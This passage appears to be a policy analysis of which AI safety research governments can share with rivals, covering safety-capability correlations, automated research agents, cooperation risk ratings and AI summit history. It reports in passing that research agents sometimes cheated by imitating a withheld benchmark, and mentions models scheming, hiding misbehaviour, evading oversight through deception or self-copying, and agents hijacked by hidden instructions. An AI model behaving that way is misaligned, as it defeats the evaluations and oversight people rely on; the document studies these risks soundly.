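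The table suggests that scores on tests of what a model knows rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often don't. Ren and colleagues noticed this too but warned against relying on it without measuring, because plausible arguments about which tests would track capability had often been wrong.

The choice of formula can make a more accurate model look better calibrated when it isn't. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second gets 0.95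 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, so it appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could hardly use WMDP to pass off capability as safety, since more capable models score worse on it. They also took the result as a sign that the potential for misuse grows significantly as models become more capable. For a government that wants to hide how strong its models are, a correlation of −0.88 between WMDP scores and capability is as revealing as one of 0.88, because anyone who saw the scores could reverse the ranking and guess fairly well which models were the most capable.

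### What later studies found

Ren and colleagues tested models that are now far behind the frontier. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were used in the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

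A model can improve its score on BBQ, a benchmark for bias, by reasoning better. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly, and a more capable model will avoid the mistake for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

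Results were different on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which looks more like a difference in caution than in capability.

Studies of how models behave under pressure mostly find a weaker link with capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, pressed models to lie, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality, as users of a public ranking site had judged it. (This was an ordinary correlation between scores, not between ranks.)

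Some of the disagreement may come from small samples and the choice of metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour appeared to trade off against refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also scored one benchmark in two ways and compared each score with results on a standard knowledge test. The correlation with knowledge was 0.71 when the score gave credit for spotting both safe and unsafe behaviour, and 0.16 when it counted only the safe cases.

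Researchers disagree on whether safety is a single property. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that models good at one tended to be good at the rest. Desai and colleagues often found weak agreement even between benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept. They also found that sharing a scoring format mattered more for agreement than sharing a concept. The 37 behaviours may therefore correlate partly because a single team tested them all within one framework.

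On balance, the evidence supports a weaker version of the 2024 finding. Scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate with capability, but the correlation depends on the benchmark, the metric and the models, and it is weak or absent for several of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most.

### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

Even a correlation of 0.9 between safety test scores and general capability would not show that work on the test makes models more capable. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Similarly, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared finished models that differed in size, data and training, and the larger ones may have done better on TruthfulQA because they knew more. Raising one model's TruthfulQA score might leave its mathematical ability unchanged.

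Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained to handle. Among ordinary image-recognition models, the more accurate ones are also better at anomaly detection. Yet some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate, so work on these methods does little to advance capabilities despite the correlation.

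A low correlation can mislead in the other direction. A developer might reduce a bad behaviour that is unrelated to capability by using training that also makes the model more capable in general. The correlation describes the safety test, so it doesn't show this externality, which comes from the training method. To find it, someone has to apply the method to a model and measure both safety and general capability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

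This weakens the strongest version of the technical objection, which says that safety and capability are so entangled that no government could separate them. The overlap is a matter of degree, and some safety work adds little capability or even removes some:

- **Anomaly detection** can warn an operator about unusual inputs without making the underlying model more accurate.
- **Removing dangerous knowledge** from a model, which researchers can check with WMDP, takes a capability away.
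- **Honesty** improved in the MASK study when the researchers used simple methods, including adjustments to a model's internal activity, whereas making models larger had not helped.
- **Resistance to hidden instructions**, which attackers plant in the web pages or documents an agent reads, can improve a great deal with targeted training. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict.

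Officials could use such differences to rate topics for exchange, but they would need measurements taken before and after each method is applied, which researchers don't always publish. These measurements can also go out of date, because a method that has no effect on a small model may help a larger one.

Some researchers object that they need stronger models to study the most serious dangers, so safety research can't avoid advancing capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on many neglected safety problems without advancing capability, and can wait to study stronger models until others build them. Their reply is more convincing for anomaly detection than for behaviour that only the strongest models show. They also assume that others will do the capability research, which is fairly likely in an AI race.

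### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies. By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent that can write code and run experiments can help make a model safer or build a stronger one. One reason OpenAI gives for automating research is that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. But it adds that nobody can assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts share this fear.

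OpenAI's figures don't show whether safety or capability gains more, because they sort the agents' work by stage, such as writing code or analysing results, rather than by purpose. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that they knew of little evidence on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and urged companies to collect it through staff surveys and other measures. They suspected that safety work would be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. An agent can test whether a change made a model better at arithmetic, but a model that hides its misbehaviour may only appear to have become safer.

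The best evidence that agents can help with safety comes from work where results are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. The researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. On all ten faults, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

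Across seven of the faults, the agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one fault. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They excluded the 2.4% of runs in which the agents cheated, for instance by building training data that imitated the benchmark.

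To protect general capability, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they did not reject methods that raised those scores. The study therefore shows that agents can make models safer with little loss of capability, but its filter wasn't designed to catch safety methods that also make models more capable.

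Other safety work is much harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a plan in which each generation of agents helps humans make the next one safe. The agents and humans would have to estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). No benchmark measures that probability, and the plan works only if the first generation of agents isn't already scheming. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is more hopeful. Its author found that agents had become far more useful over the previous six months, even for fairly conceptual work, and expects larger gains in safety research that relies more on experiments.

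Capability research has plenty of benchmarks, so agents seem likely to speed it up at least as much as the measurable part of safety research, and probably more than the part that is hard to measure. Both kinds of research may also use much the same tools. Little in Chen and colleagues' system appears specific to safety apart from the benchmarks and instructions, and someone could presumably replace those benchmarks with programming or mathematics tests and use the system to look for ways to make models stronger. A government that shared such a system with a rival could not control which benchmarks the rival used. Chen and colleagues have already published their code, so governments cannot withhold this particular system.

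## Deciding which safety topics can be shared with a rival

Officials preparing for talks with a rival usually have a list of proposed topics and some expert advice, but rarely have measurements of how much capability a safety method adds. Probably the most systematic advice comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who in April 2025 considered how cooperation between geopolitical rivals could go wrong in four areas of technical safety work.

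Governments already screen some technical cooperation. Academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the American list of export-controlled goods, and companies in the United States must report some foreign investments. But few of these checks cover the details of a particular technology. Through these checks, a university may learn that its partner has military links, but not whether a joint project on testing AI models would help the partner build stronger ones.

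Researchers also exchange a good deal without diplomats. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### Four ways that cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of safety work against four risks:

- **Advancing the global frontier.** Joint safety research could make the strongest AI systems stronger still, whoever owns them.
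- **Advancing the rival in particular.** A country that leads in AI may help its rival catch up, through the results of the research or through the knowledge and resources it provides along the way.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** Safety research can touch on other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers may need to know those networks in detail.
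- **Giving the partner an opening to do harm.** A partner could misuse shared resources or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system or around its checks.

Cooperation can help a rival catch up without making the most advanced models more capable. If American testers know a trick for getting better answers from a model and Chinese testers don't, explaining it brings the best Chinese models closer to the American ones. A joint discovery that both countries use equally well leaves the gap between them unchanged, but it makes the strongest systems more capable and perhaps more dangerous. A government should worry more about sharing the trick if it cares mostly about its lead, and more about the discovery if it cares mostly about catastrophe. If the discovery is dangerous enough, a government may have reason not to pursue the research even on its own.

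### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area on each risk:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
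| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

None of the sixteen ratings is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues mainly find that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they add that this is no reason to avoid the harder areas.

**Verification** means checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim does little to improve the system, and the two sides can agree to check only properties both already know about. But some mathematical methods for proving that a system meets its specification could reveal properties its developers hadn't noticed.

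The larger worries about verification are that it could reveal secrets and that a rival could cheat. Engineers who design checks for the other side's chips may need to know a lot about those chips, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice its security systems. A rival that helps to design a checking tool could plant a backdoor and appear to comply when it doesn't. The tool's developers could make this harder by publishing its code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

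**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices. They might set out what a company's safety framework should contain or what counts as an AI incident. Negotiators mostly write down what everyone already knows, so they have little to leak, and nobody needs access to an AI system.

Protocols have political risks instead, because countries and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require members to use international standards. China has used this requirement to justify imposing some telecommunications standards on foreign companies, after Chinese organisations had promoted those standards to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

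**Infrastructure** covers the computers and software that safety researchers use. A computing cluster meant for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, and a country that connects its own facilities to a shared project may have to reveal how they work. But sharing also gives the partners a better chance of noticing if somebody misuses the system.

The ratings for infrastructure combine very different things. AISI's testing software, Inspect, and a similar Singaporean program, Moonshot, reveal little about any country's national facilities, and the international network of safety institutes used both in a joint trial. Giving a rival access to a large computing cluster is much more serious.

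**Evaluations** measure models and don't directly improve them, but tests of dangerous capabilities often include techniques for drawing out those capabilities, which also work outside the test. A good test also gives developers a score to aim at, including developers who want the dangerous capability. Unlike tests for false or biased content, tests that concern hacking or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard for other reasons. If the two sides test a model together, the rival may gain access to the model itself.

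### Limits of the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues support with technical arguments and historical comparisons. They did not measure how much information or capability leaked in past exchanges, and they don't claim that their four risks are the only ones.

The ratings cover the risks of cooperation but by design leave out its benefits, which an official also has to weigh. Protocols score well partly because they add little to what people know, but this also means a rival may learn little from them that would prevent an accident. An official might reasonably share a moderately risky method that removes a third of the danger and withhold a document that carries minimal risk but changes nothing.

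Adding up the four ratings would also be a mistake, because three minimal risks don't make up for a fourth that involves the design of a biological weapon.

Some of the judgements may also be out of date. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons, and some models outscore experts with doctorates on certain tests of this knowledge. Details of how to test these models and draw out their full capabilities are therefore probably more sensitive now than in early 2025.

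### What unofficial experts can discuss

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), published about a year before the four-risk test, addressed the narrower problem of what experts can discuss in unofficial dialogues without leaking anything their governments want to protect. These dialogues often take up subjects before governments have fully developed their positions (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026), so participants may have no official instructions to follow.

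Guest and Williams consider two kinds of leak. The first, proliferation, is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The second, unintended capabilities disclosure, is when a rival learns how capable a country's systems already are. For instance, a rival that learns of another country's strength in AI-assisted cyber defence could invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other way.

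The four-risk test doesn't clearly cover this second kind of leak, because its category of sensitive information is mainly for strategic technology other than AI. Guest and Williams leave out espionage and other harm that a partner might do during the exchange. An official who wants to catch both problems has to use both lists.

Their advice is mostly to discuss governance and published research, and to avoid non-public technical details. Within almost every subject they find something that participants can discuss at low risk and something more dangerous:

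| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices | Lessons from using outside auditors | How a company audits a particular model |
| Regulation | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers regulators should deal with most urgently |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When researchers should hold back a publication | How developers protect model weights |
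| Possible accidents | Published research on how they might happen | Problems seen in unreleased models |
| Technical methods | Detecting anomalies | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can evade human oversight | Tests of whether a model can help build weapons |

Two other technical methods, power aversion and multi-agent safety, count as lower risk. Power aversion means discouraging AI systems from acquiring money or influence that their tasks don't require, which may even make them less capable. Multi-agent safety means keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another. Interactions between fairly simple trading programs already caused trouble in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Multi-agent safety is an especially good subject for the United States and China because neither can make such interactions safe alone if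 the other's systems take part.

Delegates can reveal information just by choosing a subject. If one side keeps bringing up biological weapons designed with AI, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first side's models have become better at designing them. It may draw the same conclusion if a company suddenly tightens its precautions. Officials can reduce this risk by proposing a broad list of dangers, but then the discussion may never reach the danger that worries the delegates most.

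Guest and Williams treat evasion tests as safer to share than weapons tests because a rival could turn a weapon against another country but would find it hard to use a model that escapes everyone's control. They admit the difference isn't complete, since a test of whether a model can copy itself and operate alone, for example, may help anyone who wants to build a better AI agent.

### Research that serves everyone's interests

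Scientists have also tried to agree on a list of research that can be shared. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore. The meeting resulted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which describes some research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that it would be in developers' own interest to share the results widely. Its model for this is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

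The participants put several kinds of work in this category:

- thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable,
- records of serious AI incidents,
- assessments of how well companies' risk-management frameworks work,
- some methods of verification,
- some research on dangerous capabilities.

In research on dangerous capabilities, the participants were willing to share a warning about a capability but more hesitant to share the technique that revealed it. A country that discovers that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to tell others so that they can prepare. But methods for drawing out more of a system's dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

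A second meeting in May 2026 produced the 2026 edition, with contributors from 13 countries. It adds the risks of open-weight models to the areas of mutual interest, because those models cross borders and nobody can recall them. It also adds chips whose built-in features let a company or country prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its technology. Bucknall and colleagues were a little more cautious about such chips, because the engineers who develop the features may first have to exchange hardware secrets.

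Shared filters are probably the most practical addition. They remove harmful material, such as instructions for biological weapons, from a model's training data. Developers can share the filters easily, and none of them benefits from training on that material. Some evidence suggests that filtering works. In one experiment described in the 2026 edition, a model trained on filtered text was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material later as models protected after their initial training.

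Even here the level of detail matters, because a filter that recognises weapons instructions well could also help somebody find them. Two governments could probably share general filtering rules with little concern, but they should think harder before sharing a list of the documents the filter caught.

The 2026 edition again treats research on dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, and adds that better tests may be critical within months. The matching passage no longer includes the warning about elicitation, although the danger remains. The edition also lists hacking among the skills that could help an AI system escape human control. This weakens the distinction between evasion tests and weapons tests, because a test of whether a model can break out of a secure computer may also measure how well it can attack one.

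The two Singapore documents give only limited independent support to the four-risk test, because both cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on all three publications. The documents do show how widely experts accept the idea, though agreement among experts doesn't commit their governments to anything. Contributors in 2026 included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba, and from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes, but the list names nobody from the American institute.

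### Which topics could survive the politics

A topic may be a poor choice even if discussing it reveals nothing sensitive, because the talks can fail to make progress. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, describes several ways this has happened. China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis telephone line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

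In September 2026 Kimmel published a survey of thirteen experts. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues about it. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress on the topic, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

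Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials rated only two of the twelve topics above 50% for feasibility:

- **Nuclear risk.** The two governments already had something to build on, because Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **Repairing open-source software.** The governments would use new AI models to find and close security flaws in software that anyone may use and alter. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but the work itself would require close cooperation.

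The experts from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic than the former officials about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. They may be more optimistic because they know better what AI specialists can agree on. Selection may also play a part, since people who expect such dialogues to fail are presumably less likely to join them. The former officials know how governments behave, but they may be generalising from talks on subjects where the two countries had less in common.

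When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the danger that present or near-future models could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons,
- biosecurity controls on models,
- risks from groups other than governments, such as terrorists,
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and all of the veterans had worked for the American side. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 raises the average by nearly 0.6 points. The large difference in outlook between the groups is more believable than the exact order of the topics.

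Some Chinese experts have reached a similar conclusion. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that the two countries would make more progress on crime, terrorism and the social problems AI creates than on defence. Their article is available in English from CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. A terrorist with a biological weapon threatens both governments, and they can discuss that threat without accepting limits on their own armed forces.

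A topic can appeal to both governments and still carry a high risk of leaks. Biological and chemical weapons did well in Kimmel's survey because the two governments' interests mostly coincide there and experts can discuss the threats in technical terms. But Bucknall and colleagues see a particular danger that technical discussion of these weapons could expose specialist knowledge. Repairing open-source software raises a similar problem, because attackers can use the same skill.

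Officials can sometimes avoid the conflict. For example, a government can promise to keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons without explaining how its command system works. Kimmel suggests a similar start on other weapons, with a working group that first shares low-risk information and later moves on to technical cooperation. The risk of leaks would grow as the talks became more useful, so officials would have to decide again at each stage which topics they could safely share.

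Other proposals sort topics differently. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for significant common ground between the two countries in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, and Kimmel took some of the survey's topics from their report. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would restrict the talks to technical best practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would leave out export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. This excludes the most obvious capability questions, but "technical best practices" could still include anything from basic checklists to detailed technical instructions.

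### One agenda item at three levels of detail

"Exchange practices for testing models before release" is a realistic agenda item, and Bessent has said he expects the United States and China to do something like it. Depending on what the delegates hand over, it could count under Bucknall and colleagues' categories as a protocol, with minimal risk throughout, or as an evaluation, with moderate risk of exposing secrets.

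Suppose the American delegation could offer a description of the steps testers follow, the questions and answers from a test about biological weapons, or its best unpublished elicitation methods. The illustrative ratings below apply the four-risk test to each. Unlike the published ratings, they go up to "high" because they concern specific material rather than a whole field.

| Risk | Steps testers follow | Questions and answers | Elicitation methods |
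|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the frontier | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Advances the rival | Minimal | Moderate | High |
| Exposes sensitive information | Minimal | High | Moderate |
| Gives an opening for harm | Minimal | High | Moderate |

The American delegates might explain that a company tests a model before release and again after major changes, that outsiders repeat some of the tests, and that someone with the power to stop the release reads the results. Sharing these steps doesn't make a model more capable or give the Chinese side access to one. The delegates should still describe the procedure in general terms, because if they mention that a company has just begun testing for a new danger, their counterparts may guess what its latest model can do.

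They could even agree on what a test report should contain. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus recommends recording the version of the system, the task, the criteria for success and the elicitation procedure, among other things. A rule that testers must record their elicitation procedure is safe to share, though a report that follows the rule may not be.

Sharing questions and answers about biological weapons would hardly affect the frontier, because a list of correct answers won't make a model better at reasoning in general. It could help the rival measure, and perhaps train, a model's skill in this subject. The worst problem is that the answers are knowledge about weapons. Even without the answers, the questions would show which steps the American specialists consider difficult.

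Sharing the questions could also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model to get them wrong, so that it appears safe but keeps the rest of its dangerous knowledge. Participants in the 2025 Singapore meeting recommended keeping test materials secure partly to stop developers from gaming them. The two sides can discuss public tests such as WMDP more freely, because both already have the questions.

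Technology might allow a compromise. Ideally, the testers would never see the model's weights, and the developer would never learn exactly which questions they asked. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A rival could then run an American test on its own model without receiving the questions. Someone would still have to decide who sees the score.

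Elicitation methods get a high rating because they would help the rival get more out of its own models. They may also reveal something about American models, because some techniques work only with a particular design or above a certain level of capability. Sharing them would do less to advance the frontier, since the country that shares them already has them, though the partners might improve them together.

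Withholding elicitation methods also carries a safety risk. If the rival's testers fail to recognise that a model is dangerous, it could harm the country that kept the better methods to itself. Officials could reduce this risk by discussing methods that are already public. They could also tell the other side that ordinary prompting missed a serious danger without explaining how testers found it, although this would still reveal something about what the model can do.

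Reasonable people could disagree with several of these ratings. Someone who thinks the rival already knows most elicitation methods would rate them lower, and someone who fears a careless release in China might share them despite a high rating. But probably no one would give all three offers the same answer. An official therefore has to sort the material under each heading, and someone in the room has to notice when a conversation moves from steps to methods.

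That person would need to understand both AI testing and national security. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government yet has an institutional set-up that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. Kimmel would also consult companies, scientists and safety organisations beforehand, because much of the expertise is outside government. Company experts are likely to know best which details are dangerous, but they could also give away the most. Guest and Williams warn that participants sometimes disclose information deliberately to build trust.

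## Setting the scope and guest list of the international AI summits

The host of a large summit has to choose topics for dozens of governments, most of which own no frontier models and have few capability secrets to protect. The host usually drafts the agenda and sends the invitations. In 2023 Britain used these powers to keep the agenda narrow and the most sensitive session small. Later hosts kept widening the agenda, and by February 2026 safety was one theme among seven.

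### A narrow scope at Bletchley

The British organisers limited the first summit to misuse and loss of control mainly because other bodies were already working on wider harms. The UK government named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI, which is a group of governments that promotes responsible AI, and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers. It also wanted a discussion small and focused enough to fit into two days.

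The organisers chose the summit's topics for their danger but defined its scope by capability. They defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so deciding whether a system fell within scope required knowing how capable it was. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already called "frontier model" an undefinable, moving target that left existing models out of regulation. Other critics suspected AI companies of using the term to protect their current products from new rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

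A week before the summit, the UK government published its discussion paper on frontier AI. To explain the risks, the paper first had to explain what the models could do and how developers were improving them. The UK government estimated that the computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, while better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed each year. It also listed cheap ways to get more out of a finished model:

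- better prompts, including the "step by step" instruction,
- tools such as web browsers and calculators,
- software that helps a model plan and carry out a long task,
- further training on a small amount of high-quality data,
- teams of AI systems that work together.

Elicitation methods like these can be among the riskiest things to give a rival. But the paper relied on published research, so a Chinese delegate could have learned little from it that Chinese developers didn't already know. A host can rely only on published research at any summit, but the drawback has grown since 2023, when governments had hardly begun to test models themselves. By 2026 their best evidence of danger often came from tests they didn't want to publish in full, so a paper based only on public research could leave out the most important warnings.

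The delegates also discussed ideas that would have required much more information about capability. Some suggested that governments should test models early in training as well as before release, and others discussed tools to forecast a model's abilities before it was trained. The UK government recorded these as more ambitious policies for later summits. These policies would require companies to tell governments about models that don't yet exist, and no government would readily pass that information to a rival.

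### China's place on the guest list

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite opposition at home. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and doubted China would keep to anything agreed at the summit. Sunak replied in a speech that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

Before the summit, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that Britain had first spoken of inviting only "like-minded" governments and then of having China present "in some capacity". It said it was ludicrous that a Chinese delegation should come and wait for other countries' decisions.

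To address this, the organisers held open discussions on the first day and smaller meetings on the second. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told Bloomberg TV that there were "some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together", and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. China is not on the published list for the second day's session on testing.

China nevertheless said afterwards that its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and that a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation. Reuters gave three possible reasons for the silence: Britain may have wanted to show a united front, China did not support the agreement on testing,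 and Wu was junior to the other participants.

It is unclear whether Wu joined the Prime Minister's small group or the ministers' meeting that the UK government had scheduled for the same time. Reuters' article refers to a ministerial meeting, but its headline refers to a leaders' meeting. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, 2023) also places Wu in the leaders' closed meetings. If he joined only the ministers, he may have heard mostly about public services, health and food supply. But even there, one roundtable was meant to develop a shared understanding of what models could do, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

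Both governments probably found the ambiguity convenient. Britain could tell critics that it had reserved the sensitive work for friendly countries, and China could tell its own public that nobody had shut it out. Either way, China did not join the plan to share test results.

The organisers had less control over what delegates said in public. In the opening session Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, took this as a reference to American chip controls, which the Commerce Department had tightened two weeks earlier. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) also quotes Drexel's view that nobody should see the summit as a sign that the two countries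 were coming together on AI.

Still, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a major diplomatic achievement and noted that Brazil, India and Indonesia had also signed. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks but kept the right to regulate differently at home, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). All the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

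Some critics thought China's reduced role was a mistake. Kampmark (2023), in *Foolish exclusions*, points out that several Chinese delegates had already endorsed a statement that went further than the declaration. Its signatories wanted compulsory registration of advanced AI systems, instant shutdown procedures and 30% of developers' research budgets to be spent on safety. The Chinese signatories were academics, so their support is weak evidence of what their government would have accepted, though Drexel suspected they had cleared a similar paper with officials.

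### Two statements at Seoul

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They widened the agenda to safety, innovation and inclusivity, and governments signed separate statements on policy and on science.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the policy statement, including 25 of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign again, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* stressed that China had attended in person and taken part in the safety discussions. Brookings suggested that China might be reluctant to endorse rules it saw as Western-centric, but said the reason wasn't clear. Brazil and Ireland didn't sign either, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a country had a serious objection.

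The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help for terrorists or other non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and the other was the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. According to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to work out thresholds for such risks and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. (Sixteen companies made their own commitments on thresholds at Seoul.)

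Only ten countries and the European Union signed the statement on safety science. They were the same ones that the UK government had listed for the testing session at Bletchley. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) covers much closer cooperation:

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities,
- creating evaluations together,
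- setting up shared technical resources,
- protecting research from theft and leaks,
- building an international network "among key partners".

The signatories therefore planned to share more about capability within the smaller group, although the 27 ministers had also said that their institutes would share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". Fear of leaks probably doesn't explain most of the 17 absences. The 17 countries that signed only the ministers' statement included India, Kenya, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, and many of the 17 may have had no institute ready to take part.

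### The network of safety institutes

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the chair.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy had signed the science statement and were potential members of the network until September. That month, the American government announced Kenya as the final member for the time being. Germany and Italy could still follow the work through the European Union, and Kenya gave the network an African member.

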